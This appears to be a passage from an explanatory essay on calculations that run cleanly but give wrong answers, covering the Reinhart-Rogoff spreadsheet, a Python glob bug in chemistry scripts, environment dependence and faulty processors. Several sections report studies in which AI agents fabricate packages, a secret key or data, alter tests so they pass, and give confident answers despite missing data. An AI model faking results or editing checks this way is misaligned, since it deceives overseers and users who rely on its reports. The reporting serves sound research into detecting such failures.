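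The researchers then ran ReLoop's tests on the 1,905 mismatched programs. The check for execution errors returned a result for 1,897 and passed 1,716 of them (90%). The perturbation test returned a result for only 375, but it did better on those, flagging 324 and passing 51. It also flagged 369 programs that matched their mathematics. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the program and the mathematics can both omit the same requirement.

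In one problem about making toys, the mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, while the program required at least as many boats as planes. The best plan under either rule was to make 89 trains and nothing else, so both gave the reference answer of 623. ReLoop marked the program as verified with full confidence. ORSMT found that a plan with one plane and no other toys was feasible in the mathematics but not in the program.

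Wang and colleagues' method, ORGEval, compares the structure of formulations instead. It represents each formulation as a graph, with a point for every variable and constraint and lines labeled with the coefficients. Two formulations match if renaming and reordering the points makes their graphs identical. This comparison doesn't require solving the problem, but it rejects formulations that express the same constraints in different ways. When Zhang and colleagues tried a graph comparison on altered formulations, it detected all 562 real changes but also rejected 499 of 787 equivalent versions.

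ORGEval needs a reference formulation, while ORSMT can use the language model's own mathematical formulation. That makes ORSMT easier to apply, but a program can match a formulation that is itself wrong. Of the 7,867 programs that matched their formulations, only 4,588 (58%) gave the correct answer.

For example, one problem was to find the cheapest mix of tour packages that met two capacity limits and two minimum quality requirements. Both the mathematics and the program left out the quality requirements, so the best plan under either was to buy no packages, at a cost of zero. The correct plan cost 16,300. ORSMT detected that the program also had a capacity limit missing from the mathematics, but fixing that mismatch left the answer at zero.

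Finding such shared omissions requires comparing the formulation with the original question. ORSMT can check requirements from the problem text, but someone must first translate them correctly into a formal notation. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model review 1,452 formulations line by line against the problem text. It flagged 410 of the 576 that gave wrong answers, but also 373 of the 876 that gave right ones.

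## Calculations that run on the wrong data

A program can match the question line by line and still give a wrong answer because some of its data is missing or false. The best-known example is a spreadsheet that two economists made years before language models could do such work.

### The Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet

In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They sorted yearly figures for 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP (the value of what a country produces in a year), then averaged economic growth in each group. Growth averaged −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP and at least 2.8% in each of the other three. Politicians who wanted to cut government spending often cited the paper. It was the only evidence on debt and growth in Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House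 of Representatives passed.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the averages. Reinhart and Rogoff had put data on their website but had not specified which series, years and methods the paper used. Herndon's professors at first assumed the mistake was his, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). In April 2013, the economists sent him their working spreadsheet.

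Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) reported in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* that a spreadsheet's formula for averages covered rows 30 to 44, although the countries filled rows 30 to 49. The formula left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The spreadsheet still returned a number because averaging 15 rows is as valid an operation as averaging 20.

| Debt as a share of GDP | Published growth | Recalculated growth |
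|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

The range error explains only a small part of the gap in the last row. Herndon and colleagues also objected to two deliberate choices. Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded some years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt. They had also averaged growth within each country and then across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with 19. Herndon and colleagues gave every year equal weight instead.

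| Calculation | Growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| All data, every year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| Range error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Country weights only | 1.9% |
| Range error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Range error and country weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and a copying mistake | −0.1% |

Most of the drop comes from the combined effect of excluding years and weighting countries equally. For example, the exclusions left New Zealand with one high-debt year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6% (miscopied as 7.9% in the summary sheet). That year counted for a seventh of the final average, the same as 19 years of British growth at 2.4%. The other six countries averaged 1.2%. Over all five of its high-debt years, New Zealand's growth averaged 2.6%.

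Of the five countries that the formula missed, only Belgium affected the published figure. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in this period, and the exclusions had already removed the years when Australia and Canada did. Adding Belgium raises the average from 0.0% to 0.3%.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the range error on the night they received the critique, but rejected the other accusations. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they wrote that they had always preferred their medians, which one extreme year affects much less. They added that their longer 2012 paper gave an average of 2.3% for high-debt countries. They had also left out Spain in the 1960s because their sources conflicted, although including it would have helped their case.

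*FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* (Rogoff, 2013) defends the weighting as normal in international finance, on the grounds that it limits the influence of errors and peculiarities in any one country's data and that a country's growth in one year is not independent of its growth in the next. Herndon and colleagues accept that this dependence between years could justify giving Britain less than 19 times New Zealand's weight, but they note that the 2010 paper contains no argument for its method.

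Rogoff also called the range error minor, and the economists' corrected figures support that. Fixing the formula raised median growth for debt above 90% of GDP from 1.6% to 1.9%, the same 0.3-point increase as in the average. Switching to a different source for New Zealand's growth had a larger effect, raising the median to 2.5%, not far below the 2.9% for debt between 60% and 90% of GDP.

### How bad input gets through

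While correcting the range, Reinhart and Rogoff checked every cell and found a few blanks that should have contained numbers. In *Errata* (2013), they put the effect on some results at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

Software handles missing values in different ways. If a column contains 10, a missing value and 20, pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, skips the missing value by default and returns a mean of 15. If the missing value was really 0, the correct mean is 10, and if it was 60, the correct mean is 30. Skipping is often convenient, but it produces a believable number even when that number is wrong. For the same column, NumPy's ordinary mean function returns "nan" ("not a number"), and Python's *statistics* module stops with an error if the missing entry is `None`, the language's usual marker for an absent value.

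Other mistakes change a value into a different valid one. Spreadsheet software has turned the gene name SEPT2 into the second of September. The text "03/04/2026" means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain, and a program that assumes the wrong format will put a sale in the wrong month. If one warehouse records weights in kilograms and another in pounds, a program can still add them up, but the total will be wrong.

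A file can also be out of date. If a script downloads `sales.csv` every month and this month's download fails, last month's copy may still be in the folder, and the next script will read it without trouble. Programmers sometimes make this kind of problem worse by supplying a default:

```
try:
    rate = download_rate("EUR", "USD")
except Exception:
    rate = 1.0
```

If the download fails, the program treats a euro as worth one dollar. With a true rate of 1.10, it would report sales of €200,000 as $200,000 instead of $220,000. Without the `try` and `except` lines, the program would stop, and the user would know the rate was missing.

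### Questions whose data somebody removed

In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice that they lack the data to answer a question. They took questions that models could answer from spreadsheets and other data files, then damaged the files. Some changes deleted a necessary column, value or file, and others introduced contradictions, such as two different columns with the same heading. Human experts checked that the questions had become unanswerable, which left 1,205 cases. The eight models tested could inspect the files and run Python before answering.

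The correct response was to identify the problem and either refuse to answer or ask for clarification. GPT-5.5 did best, but it fully refused only 13% of the questions from one source and 20% of those from the other. It gave no valid refusal on 67% and 70%, respectively, and on the rest it noticed a problem but still gave a speculative or substitute answer. Claude Sonnet 5 gave no valid refusal on 80% and 84%.

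Some of those failures were empty or unusable responses, but for one of the two sources, about three quarters were unsupported answers that mentioned no problem. The models scored higher when warned about damaged data, but their scores stayed low. They had much more trouble recognising contradictions than missing data. On a scale where a full refusal earns 100% and a partial one 50%, the models averaged 16.5% for missing data and 0.5% for contradictions.

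One task was to calculate the average performance score of a company's contract staff. The researchers had deleted the "Total Score" column but left four columns of scores for separate aspects of performance. When Gemini 3 Pro couldn't find the missing column, it created a new "Total Score" by averaging the four, because they used a similar scale. It reported a mean of 3.16 and classed 16% of the staff as high performers. In the original file, the mean was above 3.9 and more than half the staff were high performers.

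In another case, the researchers removed one supplier's transaction amount, which had been recorded as "30,000+" dollars. Gemini averaged the number of transactions over 21 suppliers and the amounts over 20, and reported a mean amount of $311,100. Counting the missing amount as $30,000 would have lowered the mean to about $297,700. A human analyst might reasonably have used the 20 known amounts too, but should have told the reader that one was missing.

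Qwen3.6-27B had to count the people who appeared in two lists, one of which the researchers had removed. The model detected that the file was missing, wrote a program that printed zero in that case, and answered "0". The correct count from the two original files was 30.

### Repairs that only remove the error

If a program tries to read a column called "Total Score" from a pandas table that doesn't have one, it stops with a `KeyError` that includes the column's name. The user then knows what to look for, which makes the error far more useful than a wrong result such as 3.16. But in a system that returns errors to a language model for repair, the model may change the program until the error disappears.

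A simple calculation shows what such a loop selects. Suppose each attempted repair is correct with probability *c*, wrong but able to run with probability *w*, and otherwise fails again. If the attempts are independent and the loop stops at the first clean run, the probability that the program it keeps is wrong is:

> w / (w + c)

If *c* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.2, 40% of the programs the loop keeps are wrong. That is lower than the 70% of individual repairs that are wrong, because the loop discards those that crash. But if the necessary data doesn't exist, no repair can be correct, so *c* is zero and every program the loop keeps is wrong. With *w* still at 0.2, the chance of producing a wrong program that runs then rises from 20% with one attempt to 89% with ten.

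Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested this situation with software packages instead of data. AI agents had to set up programs so that their tests passed, but each program required a package that the agents had no legitimate way to get. The tests could pass only if an agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests. Agents in one system, SetupX, did this in all 16 runs when the instructions didn't forbid it. They still did it in 15 of 24 runs after Matter added an explicit rule against writing substitutes.

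In another case, a program's test depended on a secret key that wasn't available. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then made one up. It wrote a package that returned the invented key and changed the test's expected answer to match. When Matter removed parts of three other programs that were available from public sources, the same system restored them correctly.

The most effective remedy combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. In a simple agent system that Matter built, neither of the two models tested wrote a substitute in any of the 16 runs with this remedy. Existing systems needed more changes. In one, the remedy worked only after Matter also replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.

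Agents have invented scientific data for similar reasons. *GenoMAS* (2025), which describes a system for analysing genetic data, reports that an agent couldn't read the patient records in a study of atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries. The agent labelled a random 40% of the samples as having the disease and gave every sample a random age and sex. The program used a fixed seed, so rerunning it would produce the same invented values. This happened in only two sets of patients, and in both the agent's notes recorded that the data was synthetic.

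Agents in *PRBench* (2026) had to reproduce the results of published physics papers. In several tasks, after their simulations crashed or ran too slowly, they filled the output files with fixed values or manually fitted curves, although the instructions forbade this. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, found fake evidence of success in 26% of failed attempts. The fabrication began once the agent could no longer recover from its earlier mistakes.

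### What a log can establish about data

A run log can record which files a program opened, when each file last changed, and what order the program read them in, which can also affect the result. It can also include a hash of each file, such as SHA-256, a 64-character code that in practice changes if even one byte of the file does. *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026) uses such hashes to identify the exact test files behind its reports. In the sales example, a hash identical to last month's would suggest that the download had failed.

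Logging row counts can also reveal that a calculation ran on the wrong data. A log entry of "15 countries averaged" would have exposed the Reinhart-Rogoff range error to anyone who knew there should be 20. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a case in which pandas read a scientific data file with no column headings and used the first row of data as headings. When the program later joined this table to another, the result had 260 times as many rows as it should have, but the program raised no error. A monitor that flagged any table growing more than fivefold caught the problem on a sample of 100 rows.

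The harness should write the log, because an agent that invents results could also invent a record of producing them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that 83% of AI research systems release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution traces that would let an outsider check where a number came from.

Even a complete log can't establish that the data is true. It can record a file's fingerprint even if the patients in the file are invented. In one of the damaged files that Shi and colleagues made, two rows recorded the same batch of range hoods, one with a quantity of 43 and the other with 25. Claude Sonnet 5 added both and reported a total of 1,176, when the right total was either 1,151 or 1,133. A log would show that the program read 41 rows, but not which quantity was correct.

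A log also can't establish that accurate records are the right ones for the question. The researchers merged the monthly sheets of a personnel workbook without keeping the month each record came from. Asked which store had the oldest staff each month, GPT-5.5 grouped employees by the month they were hired. The hiring dates were real, but they didn't show who was working at each store in a given month.

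Reinhart and Rogoff faced a harder version of this problem after they corrected their formula. Two sources disagreed about whether New Zealand's postwar boom and slump came in 1950 and 1951 or a year later, and the country's official GDP statistics begin only in 1955. Average growth in high-debt countries was 1.0% with one source and 2.0% with the other. The choice of source changed the average over three times as much as the range error did, and Reinhart and Rogoff wrote that the correct dates weren't obvious from the available information.

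## Chemistry scripts whose results depended on the operating system

In 2019, chemists at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa reported that a set of Python scripts gave different answers on different operating systems, even with the same code and input files. The Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet, by contrast, showed the same wrong average on every computer.

Philip Williams's group had extracted several compounds from cyanobacteria and wanted to know their structures. Chemists often use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) for this, which gives a number called a chemical shift, in parts per million (ppm), for atoms such as carbon and hydrogen. Chemists then calculate the shifts that each candidate structure should have and choose the candidate that best fits the measurements. According to Chemistry World, each of the group's compounds could have any of eight spatial arrangements, which are hard to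 tell apart by NMR.

The group processed its calculations with the "Willoughby-Hoye" scripts, which Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye had published in 2014. A graduate student, Yuheng Luo, was checking the results when his values failed to match the group's earlier ones, as Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors* reports. The chemists then tried four systems. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* gives the values from their paper:

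| Operating system | Calculated shift (ppm) |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16 (Linux) | 172.4 |

The correct value was 173.2. By then 158 studies had cited the 2014 paper. Not all of them used the scripts, but readers can't easily tell which results are wrong, because chemists rarely mention their operating system.

### How the files got mixed up

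A molecule in solution keeps changing shape. Each shape, or conformer, has its own energy and its own shifts, and the measured shift is an average over all of them. Low-energy conformers count for more because the molecule spends more time in them. The scripts calculate this average with Boltzmann weights:

> pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / RT) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ / RT)
>
> average shift = Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ

Here Eᵢ is the energy of conformer i above the lowest-energy conformer, δᵢ is its shift, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. The script *nmr-data_compilation.py* in Willoughby (2013) sets T to 298 kelvin and R to 0.001986 kcal/mol per kelvin, so RT is about 0.592 kcal/mol.

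Suppose a molecule has two conformers with energies of 0 and 1 kcal/mol and shifts of 170 and 180 ppm. The exponentials are 1 and about 0.185, which gives weights of 84.4% and 15.6%.

| Pairing | Calculation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.844 × 170 + 0.156 × 180 | 171.6 |
| Swapped | 0.844 × 180 + 0.156 × 170 | 178.4 |

The swap changes the answer by about 6.9 ppm, which is the difference between the weights times the difference between the shifts. If the two energies were equal, it would change nothing. Even when a program mispairs the numbers, the average stays between the lowest and highest shift, so the answer rarely looks absurd. The errors in the Hawaiʻi calculation were under 1 ppm, but Chemistry World notes that they could be much larger for other molecules.

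The script read the energies and the shifts from separate files, which it found with `glob`, a Python function that lists the files whose names match a pattern. It then paired the first energy with the first set of shifts, the second with the second, and so on. The pairs are correct only if both kinds of file are listed in the same order of conformers, but `glob` returns names in whatever order the operating system supplies them.

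Windows 10 and Mavericks happened to list the files in a suitable order. Apple replaced the Mac's standard file system between Mavericks and Mojave, which probably explains why the scripts produced a wrong result on Mojave. Linux systems often list files in an order that looks random.

A mispaired calculation raises no error. The files exist, the numbers are valid, and the weights add up to 100%. The script then prints that it "successfully performed the Boltzmann weighting", as it does whenever execution reaches the last line.

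Luo and Rui Sun, who supervised the work, added a line that sorts the file names and a check that compares the conformer numbers in them. If the numbers don't match, the corrected script prints a warning and stops before it writes any results. But it does so by calling Python's `exit()` without an argument, which gives exit status 0. A harness that checked only the exit status would count the run as a success.

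### Program or environment

A month after the news broke, Bucher (2019) proposed in *Deterministic globbing* that Python's `glob` always sort its results. Programmers had already requested this twice, and Python's developers had rejected it because users could sort the list themselves.

Raymond Hettinger, another Python developer, opposed the change because sorting would only have hidden the real mistake. The script relied on the position of each file in a list, so adding, renaming or removing a file could still have broken it. Nathaniel Smith disagreed, arguing that the chemists had tested their script and got correct results on their system, so it would have worked for everyone else if `glob` had behaved the same way on every system. He found that sorting added about 4% to processor time in the worst case. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, sided with Hettinger and closed the request.

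Ruby's developers made the opposite choice in January 2020, when they made sorting the default. Morris (2013) had requested this in *Dir.glob should return sorted file list*, pointing out that Ruby's version of the function returned sorted names on a Mac but not on Ubuntu. The developers rejected the request at first because the documentation already described the order as system-dependent.

Hettinger was right about where the mistake lay. A program that needs matching files should match them by name. In the Python forum thread *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, a participant showed how to do this by going through one kind of file, working out the name of each file's partner, and stopping if the partner is missing. That would work regardless of the order in which the files were listed.

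But the chemists had little chance of finding the mistake themselves. The script dates from 2013, and according to the same thread, Python's documentation was ambiguous about the order of file names until 2016. Willoughby said that six years earlier the operating system had handled the sorting. That was true of the systems on which the script worked, but Linux has never guaranteed sorted file names, and tests on a system that sorts them could not have revealed the problem.

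Computer scientists call behaviour unspecified when the rules of a language or library allow several outcomes. In such cases, the program text alone may not determine the output. All four systems followed Python's rules, but those rules did not require one particular output from the program. There are six ways to pair energies with shifts for three conformers, and 3,628,800 for ten.

A clean run on any system in the table still certifies the narrow claim, because that claim includes the environment. The broader claim that the program and its input alone determine the output is false for all of these systems, including the two that printed the correct 173.2.

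Running the script on a second computer might not have revealed the problem. Someone who compared Windows 10 with Mavericks would have seen the same result on both and could easily have concluded that the operating system made no difference.

### Versions, settings and the order of addition

Many other parts of an environment can change a result without causing an error. Until 2019, the `sample` function in the statistical language R was slightly more likely to choose some items than others in very large populations. Version 3.6.0 corrected this by changing the default method, so the same random seed can now produce a different result. For example, shuffling the numbers from 1 to 10 with the seed set to 1 gives an order that starts with 3 in older versions and 9 in newer ones.

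*Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025) describes a system that estimates employment and population figures for the country's regions, and measures how much the results depend on library versions. With every library version fixed, the output files were byte-for-byte identical. Newer versions of the numerical libraries changed the figures by at most 0.01 persons, but a later minor release of the machine-learning library changed the estimates of regional working-age population by up to 38,900 people. The team now treats an upgrade of that library as a change of method.

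A program can also behave differently from one run to the next on the same computer. Python normally changes the order of strings in a set each time it starts, so a program that takes the "first" item may get a different one on each run. Programs that read the clock or download data can vary too. A script that uses the latest exchange rate can't reproduce Friday's result on Monday unless someone saved Friday's rate.

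A sale at 03:00 on 1 December in London takes place at 22:00 on 30 November in New York, so if a program uses the computer's local time, its monthly totals will depend on where it runs. Date formatting can also vary between operating systems, because Python uses the operating system's C library to format dates, as Enthought's *No Zero Padding with strftime()* explains.

Arithmetic depends on the environment too, because computers round after each operation. In ordinary Python arithmetic:

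```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  gives  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  gives  0.6
```

The difference is tiny, but a program that rejects any total above 0.6 would reject the first total and accept the second. The order can matter much more when large numbers cancel. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the numbers that the standard format can store near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart. Subtracting first gives 1. When several processor cores add up parts of a long list, the order of addition may depend on which core finishes first.

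Compilers can also affect how often a result is rounded. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third with one rounding instead of two, and compilers differ in when they use this option. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes compressing the same language model on two computers with different processors and compilers. Each computer produced identical files on ten successive runs, but the two computers' files differed from each other, so repeating the run on one computer did not show whether the other would produce the same file. The difference came from how the compilers used the single-rounding option, and changing a compiler setting removed it.

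Such differences are usually small, but in some programs they can be large. *LLM4FP* (2025) used a language model to write programs that would give different results under different compilers, and some of the results differed in all 16 digits. These programs are deliberately difficult, so they don't indicate how common the problem is in ordinary calculations.

### Agent-written code on a clean machine

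An AI agent often installs packages while it works, so a program that runs for the agent may not run for anyone else. To test this, researchers move the program to a clean environment, which contains little beyond the operating system and the programming language's own tools, and install only the packages the agent listed.

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini for 100 projects each, with a complete list of packages and versions for every project. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without changes. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

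Most of the 95 failures had little to do with the environment. Bugs in the code caused 50, and missing packages caused only 10. The successful projects had gaps in their package lists that were harder to notice. For one machine-learning project, the agent listed three packages, but the program loaded 52. Nobody had recorded the versions of the unlisted packages, so a later installation might use different versions.

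*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, October 2026) reported a larger test, with 50 tasks in each of four languages. On the first attempt, 96% of Claude Code's JavaScript projects ran, compared with 86% in Python, 36% in C++ and 18% in Java. All 200 ran after up to ten rounds of repair. Of the 32 initial failures in C++, 28 happened because Claude Code had assumed that the machine already had a system library, such as one for encryption. Each error message named the missing library, which made these failures easy to repair.

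Claude's Java projects ran 80% of the time in the 2025 study, so the rates depend heavily on the tasks and the test setup. The researchers asked Claude Code for each project three times, in separate conversations, and in 183 comparisons it never listed the same packages all three times. Two people who ask the same agent for the same program will probably run it in different environments.

According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), language models also tend to specify library versions from before 2022, many of which need a component that Python 3.12 no longer includes. The missing component usually causes an error, which makes the problem visible.

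Both studies of agent-written projects counted a project as successful if it ran. Neither tested whether it gave the same output in two environments. *PaperDoctor* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing scientific papers, comes closer, because it compares the results of new runs with the numbers in the papers:

| Papers | Reproduction plans | Ran | Matched the reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
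| Selected papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference | 167 | 132 | 19 |
| AI-written papers | 86 | 18 | 13 |

Among the plans that ran, the AI-written papers had the higher share of matches, but only 18 ran, and those may have been the simplest. A mismatch could also come from an error in the original number or different settings in the new run, rather than from the environment. Still, only 14% of the ICML runs that finished matched the published number, so a finished run was poor evidence of a successful reproduction.

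Asking a language model the same question again is a different test from rerunning its program. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) repeated the same data-analysis request ten times in each of several setups. The code was almost always valid, but the programs differed in how they sorted records, handled missing values and selected rows. The resulting slopes differed in sign, though most were not statistically significant. An overseer who wants to check an earlier answer needs the program that produced it, because a new request may produce a different program.

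### What a record must contain

The certified claim states that program P, run on input d in environment E, gave output o. Someone else can check it only with a record of all four:

| Part of the claim | What to record |
|---|---|
| P | The exact program text and the command that started it |
| d | Every input file and its hash, the order in which the program read the files, and copies of any downloaded data |
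| E | Versions of the interpreter and all installed packages, including the ones that other packages brought in; the operating system, file system and processor; compiler options; random seeds and methods; the time, time zone, language and number of threads |
| o | The output files and their hashes, any messages, and the exit status |

Few calculations need all of this. The versions of Python and NumPy would be enough for the standard deviation of ten numbers, but the chemists needed more. Naming the operating system would have helped readers find suspect papers, but it would not have settled whether a given result was wrong, because the order of files on Linux depends on the system's configuration, according to ChemistryViews. A log with one line per conformer, showing which energy file the script had paired with which shift file, would have settled it.

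A container image packages a program with its libraries, so it stores much of E in a single file. But a container still uses the host computer's processor and operating system core, and it may read files from the host's storage. The Willoughby-Hoye scripts could therefore have given different answers on different hosts, even when run from the same image.

People often don't record the environment in which code ran. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examined 198 published files of compressed language models and found that none recorded the environment that produced it. A code repository is also not enough to show that an agent reproduced a paper's result. As *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, an agent that only wrote plausible code can leave behind the same repository.

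Good records make results much easier to reproduce. *ReproBridge* (2026) tested four language models on packages that contained cleaned-up code, instructions for building the environment, scripts to launch each experiment, and a guide. All four models reproduced published results more than 90% of the time on average. Success fell most when the researchers removed the code or the environment instructions.

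Where the reproduction starts also matters. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a single command recreates four figures and a table byte for byte, without network access or files from outside the project, but it starts from stored records of the experiments. Repeating the experiments would mean querying language models again, which don't give the same output every time.

### Exact copies of a wrong answer

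If Williams's group had stored the Ubuntu environment perfectly, including the order of the files, anyone could have rerun the script and reproduced its output to the last byte, but the result, 172.4, would still have been wrong. In an unchanged environment, a wrong program is about as likely to repeat its output as a correct one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so a match provides almost no evidence that the program is correct. It is good evidence that the record is complete and that nobody altered the output.

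The chemists found the mistake because their environments differed, which is a reason to rerun important calculations on a different system as well as on an exact copy of the first. The comparison should ignore harmless rounding differences, and the right tolerance depends on the question. When the Colombian team changes platforms, it allows each figure to move by at most 12% of the typical size in that figure's column. That would be far too loose for the chemists. The 172.4 computed on Ubuntu is less than 0.5% below the correct value, but differences of that size can affect which structure fits best.

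Testers can also vary the environment on purpose. One participant in the Python forum thread suggested that `glob` should reverse its list at random, which would take little computation and would expose programs that rely on the order. Van Rossum thought that went too far. It also would not have exposed this mistake, at least if the original script, like the corrected one, made one list of all the files and then split it by type. Reversing that list would reverse the energies and the shifts together, so every pair would still match. A full shuffle would produce mismatched pairs half the time with two conformers and almost always with ten. Shuffling would not reveal a wrong temperature in the formula, though, because the script would give the same wrong shift whenever the pairs matched.

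## Wrong results from processors and compilers

The chemists' code gave different answers on different operating systems, all of which followed Python's rules. But processors and compilers sometimes violate their specifications, so even a program whose behavior is fully specified can run without errors and print a wrong result. When hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error, engineers call it silent data corruption.

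### A processor core that lost files

Facebook, now Meta, stored many files in compressed form and decompressed them on request across a cluster of machines. The software first calculated each file's size and skipped any file whose size was zero. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that a faulty processor calculated a size of zero for some files that had contents, so the software never wrote them to the output database. The software didn't stop with an error at that point, and the loss became apparent only later, when an application needed the files and couldn't recover them.

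The same job lost files on some runs but not others. Engineers logged every step on every machine until they traced the problem to one host, whose system logs showed nothing wrong. The failures on that host looked random until the engineers restricted the program to a single thread. Certain numbers then produced errors every time, but only on core 59, one of the processor's independent calculating units.

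The size calculation raised 1.1 to a power and kept the whole-number part. These are some of the results from the faulty processor:

| Calculation | Correct whole-number part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1⁷⁸ | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 26,854 | 32,809 |
| 1.1³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1⁻³ | 0 | 1 |

To find the faulty instruction, the engineers had to see what the processor was executing. The program was written in Scala, which the computer translates into machine instructions as the program runs. Their first listing of those instructions had 430,000 lines, which they cut to 60 that still reproduced the error. They then used the short version as a test and found the same fault on other machines. With a larger library of tests, Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines.

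*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports similar faults at Google and calls the faulty cores "mercurial". Google's engineers noticed them when a few servers began to give wrong answers after a change to a low-level library. The change was correct, but it made servers use some rare instructions more often. Google estimated that there were a few such cores per several thousand machines, according to *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a commentary that quotes both papers at length.

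One of Google's processor cores encrypted messages incorrectly, but reversed its own error when it decrypted them. The core therefore recovered the original message, while any other machine got gibberish. A programmer who tested the encryption by decrypting on the same core would have concluded that it worked.

### How often chips give wrong answers

In more recent estimates, about one chip in a thousand is affected. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives that estimate for Google's data centres, regardless of chip type. Across 11 computing platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer generations were not clearly better. Meta (2025), in an account of its AI hardware, also reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of bits flipped by radiation.

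A defective chip still gives correct results most of the time. On two of Google's platforms, the median defective processor gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or one every 51 days. The median defective AI accelerator, a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI models need, gave one every 45 days of checked training. If one processor in a thousand is defective, multiplying the processor rate by that share gives roughly one wrong output per 1.2 million hours of use, averaged over good and bad processors.

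ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, made a similar measurement on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most widely used to train AI models. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million hours. An incident differs from a single wrong output, and Google's figure uses a median, so the two numbers are close partly by luck, but their order of magnitude is probably right.

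The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because tests miss many defective chips. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines they knew were faulty, and the diagnostics detected two. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another ByteDance study, found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. When the researchers replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in a hundred million replays. Temperatures, clock speeds and error counters looked normal. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use.

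Repeating a calculation on the same machine catches some of these faults. Vavelidou (2026) reports that the defects most likely to escape factory tests are inconsistent, meaning that the same instruction with the same inputs can give two different outputs. The paper's tool, *ITHICA*, makes programs execute instructions twice and compare the results. On more than 3,000 servers, these checks identified 39% more defective machines than the industry's usual tests. But core 59 returned 0 for 1.1⁵³ every time, so repeating the calculation there would not have exposed the error, while running it on a different core would have.

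### Compilers and random programs

A compiler translates a program and usually rearranges it to make it faster. A mistake in either step, called a miscompilation, can make the program give wrong results even on hardware that works correctly.

Testing a compiler on many programs is hard because the tester needs to know what each one should print. Random differential testing removes this need. A generator writes random programs, several compilers translate each one, and the tester runs all the versions. If their outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. The method can't detect a mistake that all the compilers share.

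Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built such a generator, Csmith, for C. It has to avoid anything that C leaves unspecified, such as the order in which a program evaluates function arguments, because correct compilers can differ there. In three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. By November 2013 the total was 481 bugs, of which about 120 were miscompilations, according to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019).

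One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source code requires. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the team as saying that CompCert had none of the optimization bugs they had found in every other compiler. The bugs Csmith found in CompCert lay outside the proof. Some were in the then-unverified part that reads the source code. Another arose because the proof's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. This omission is a model gap in Krentsel and colleagues' sense, but it did no harm because the next tool in the chain rejected the oversized number.

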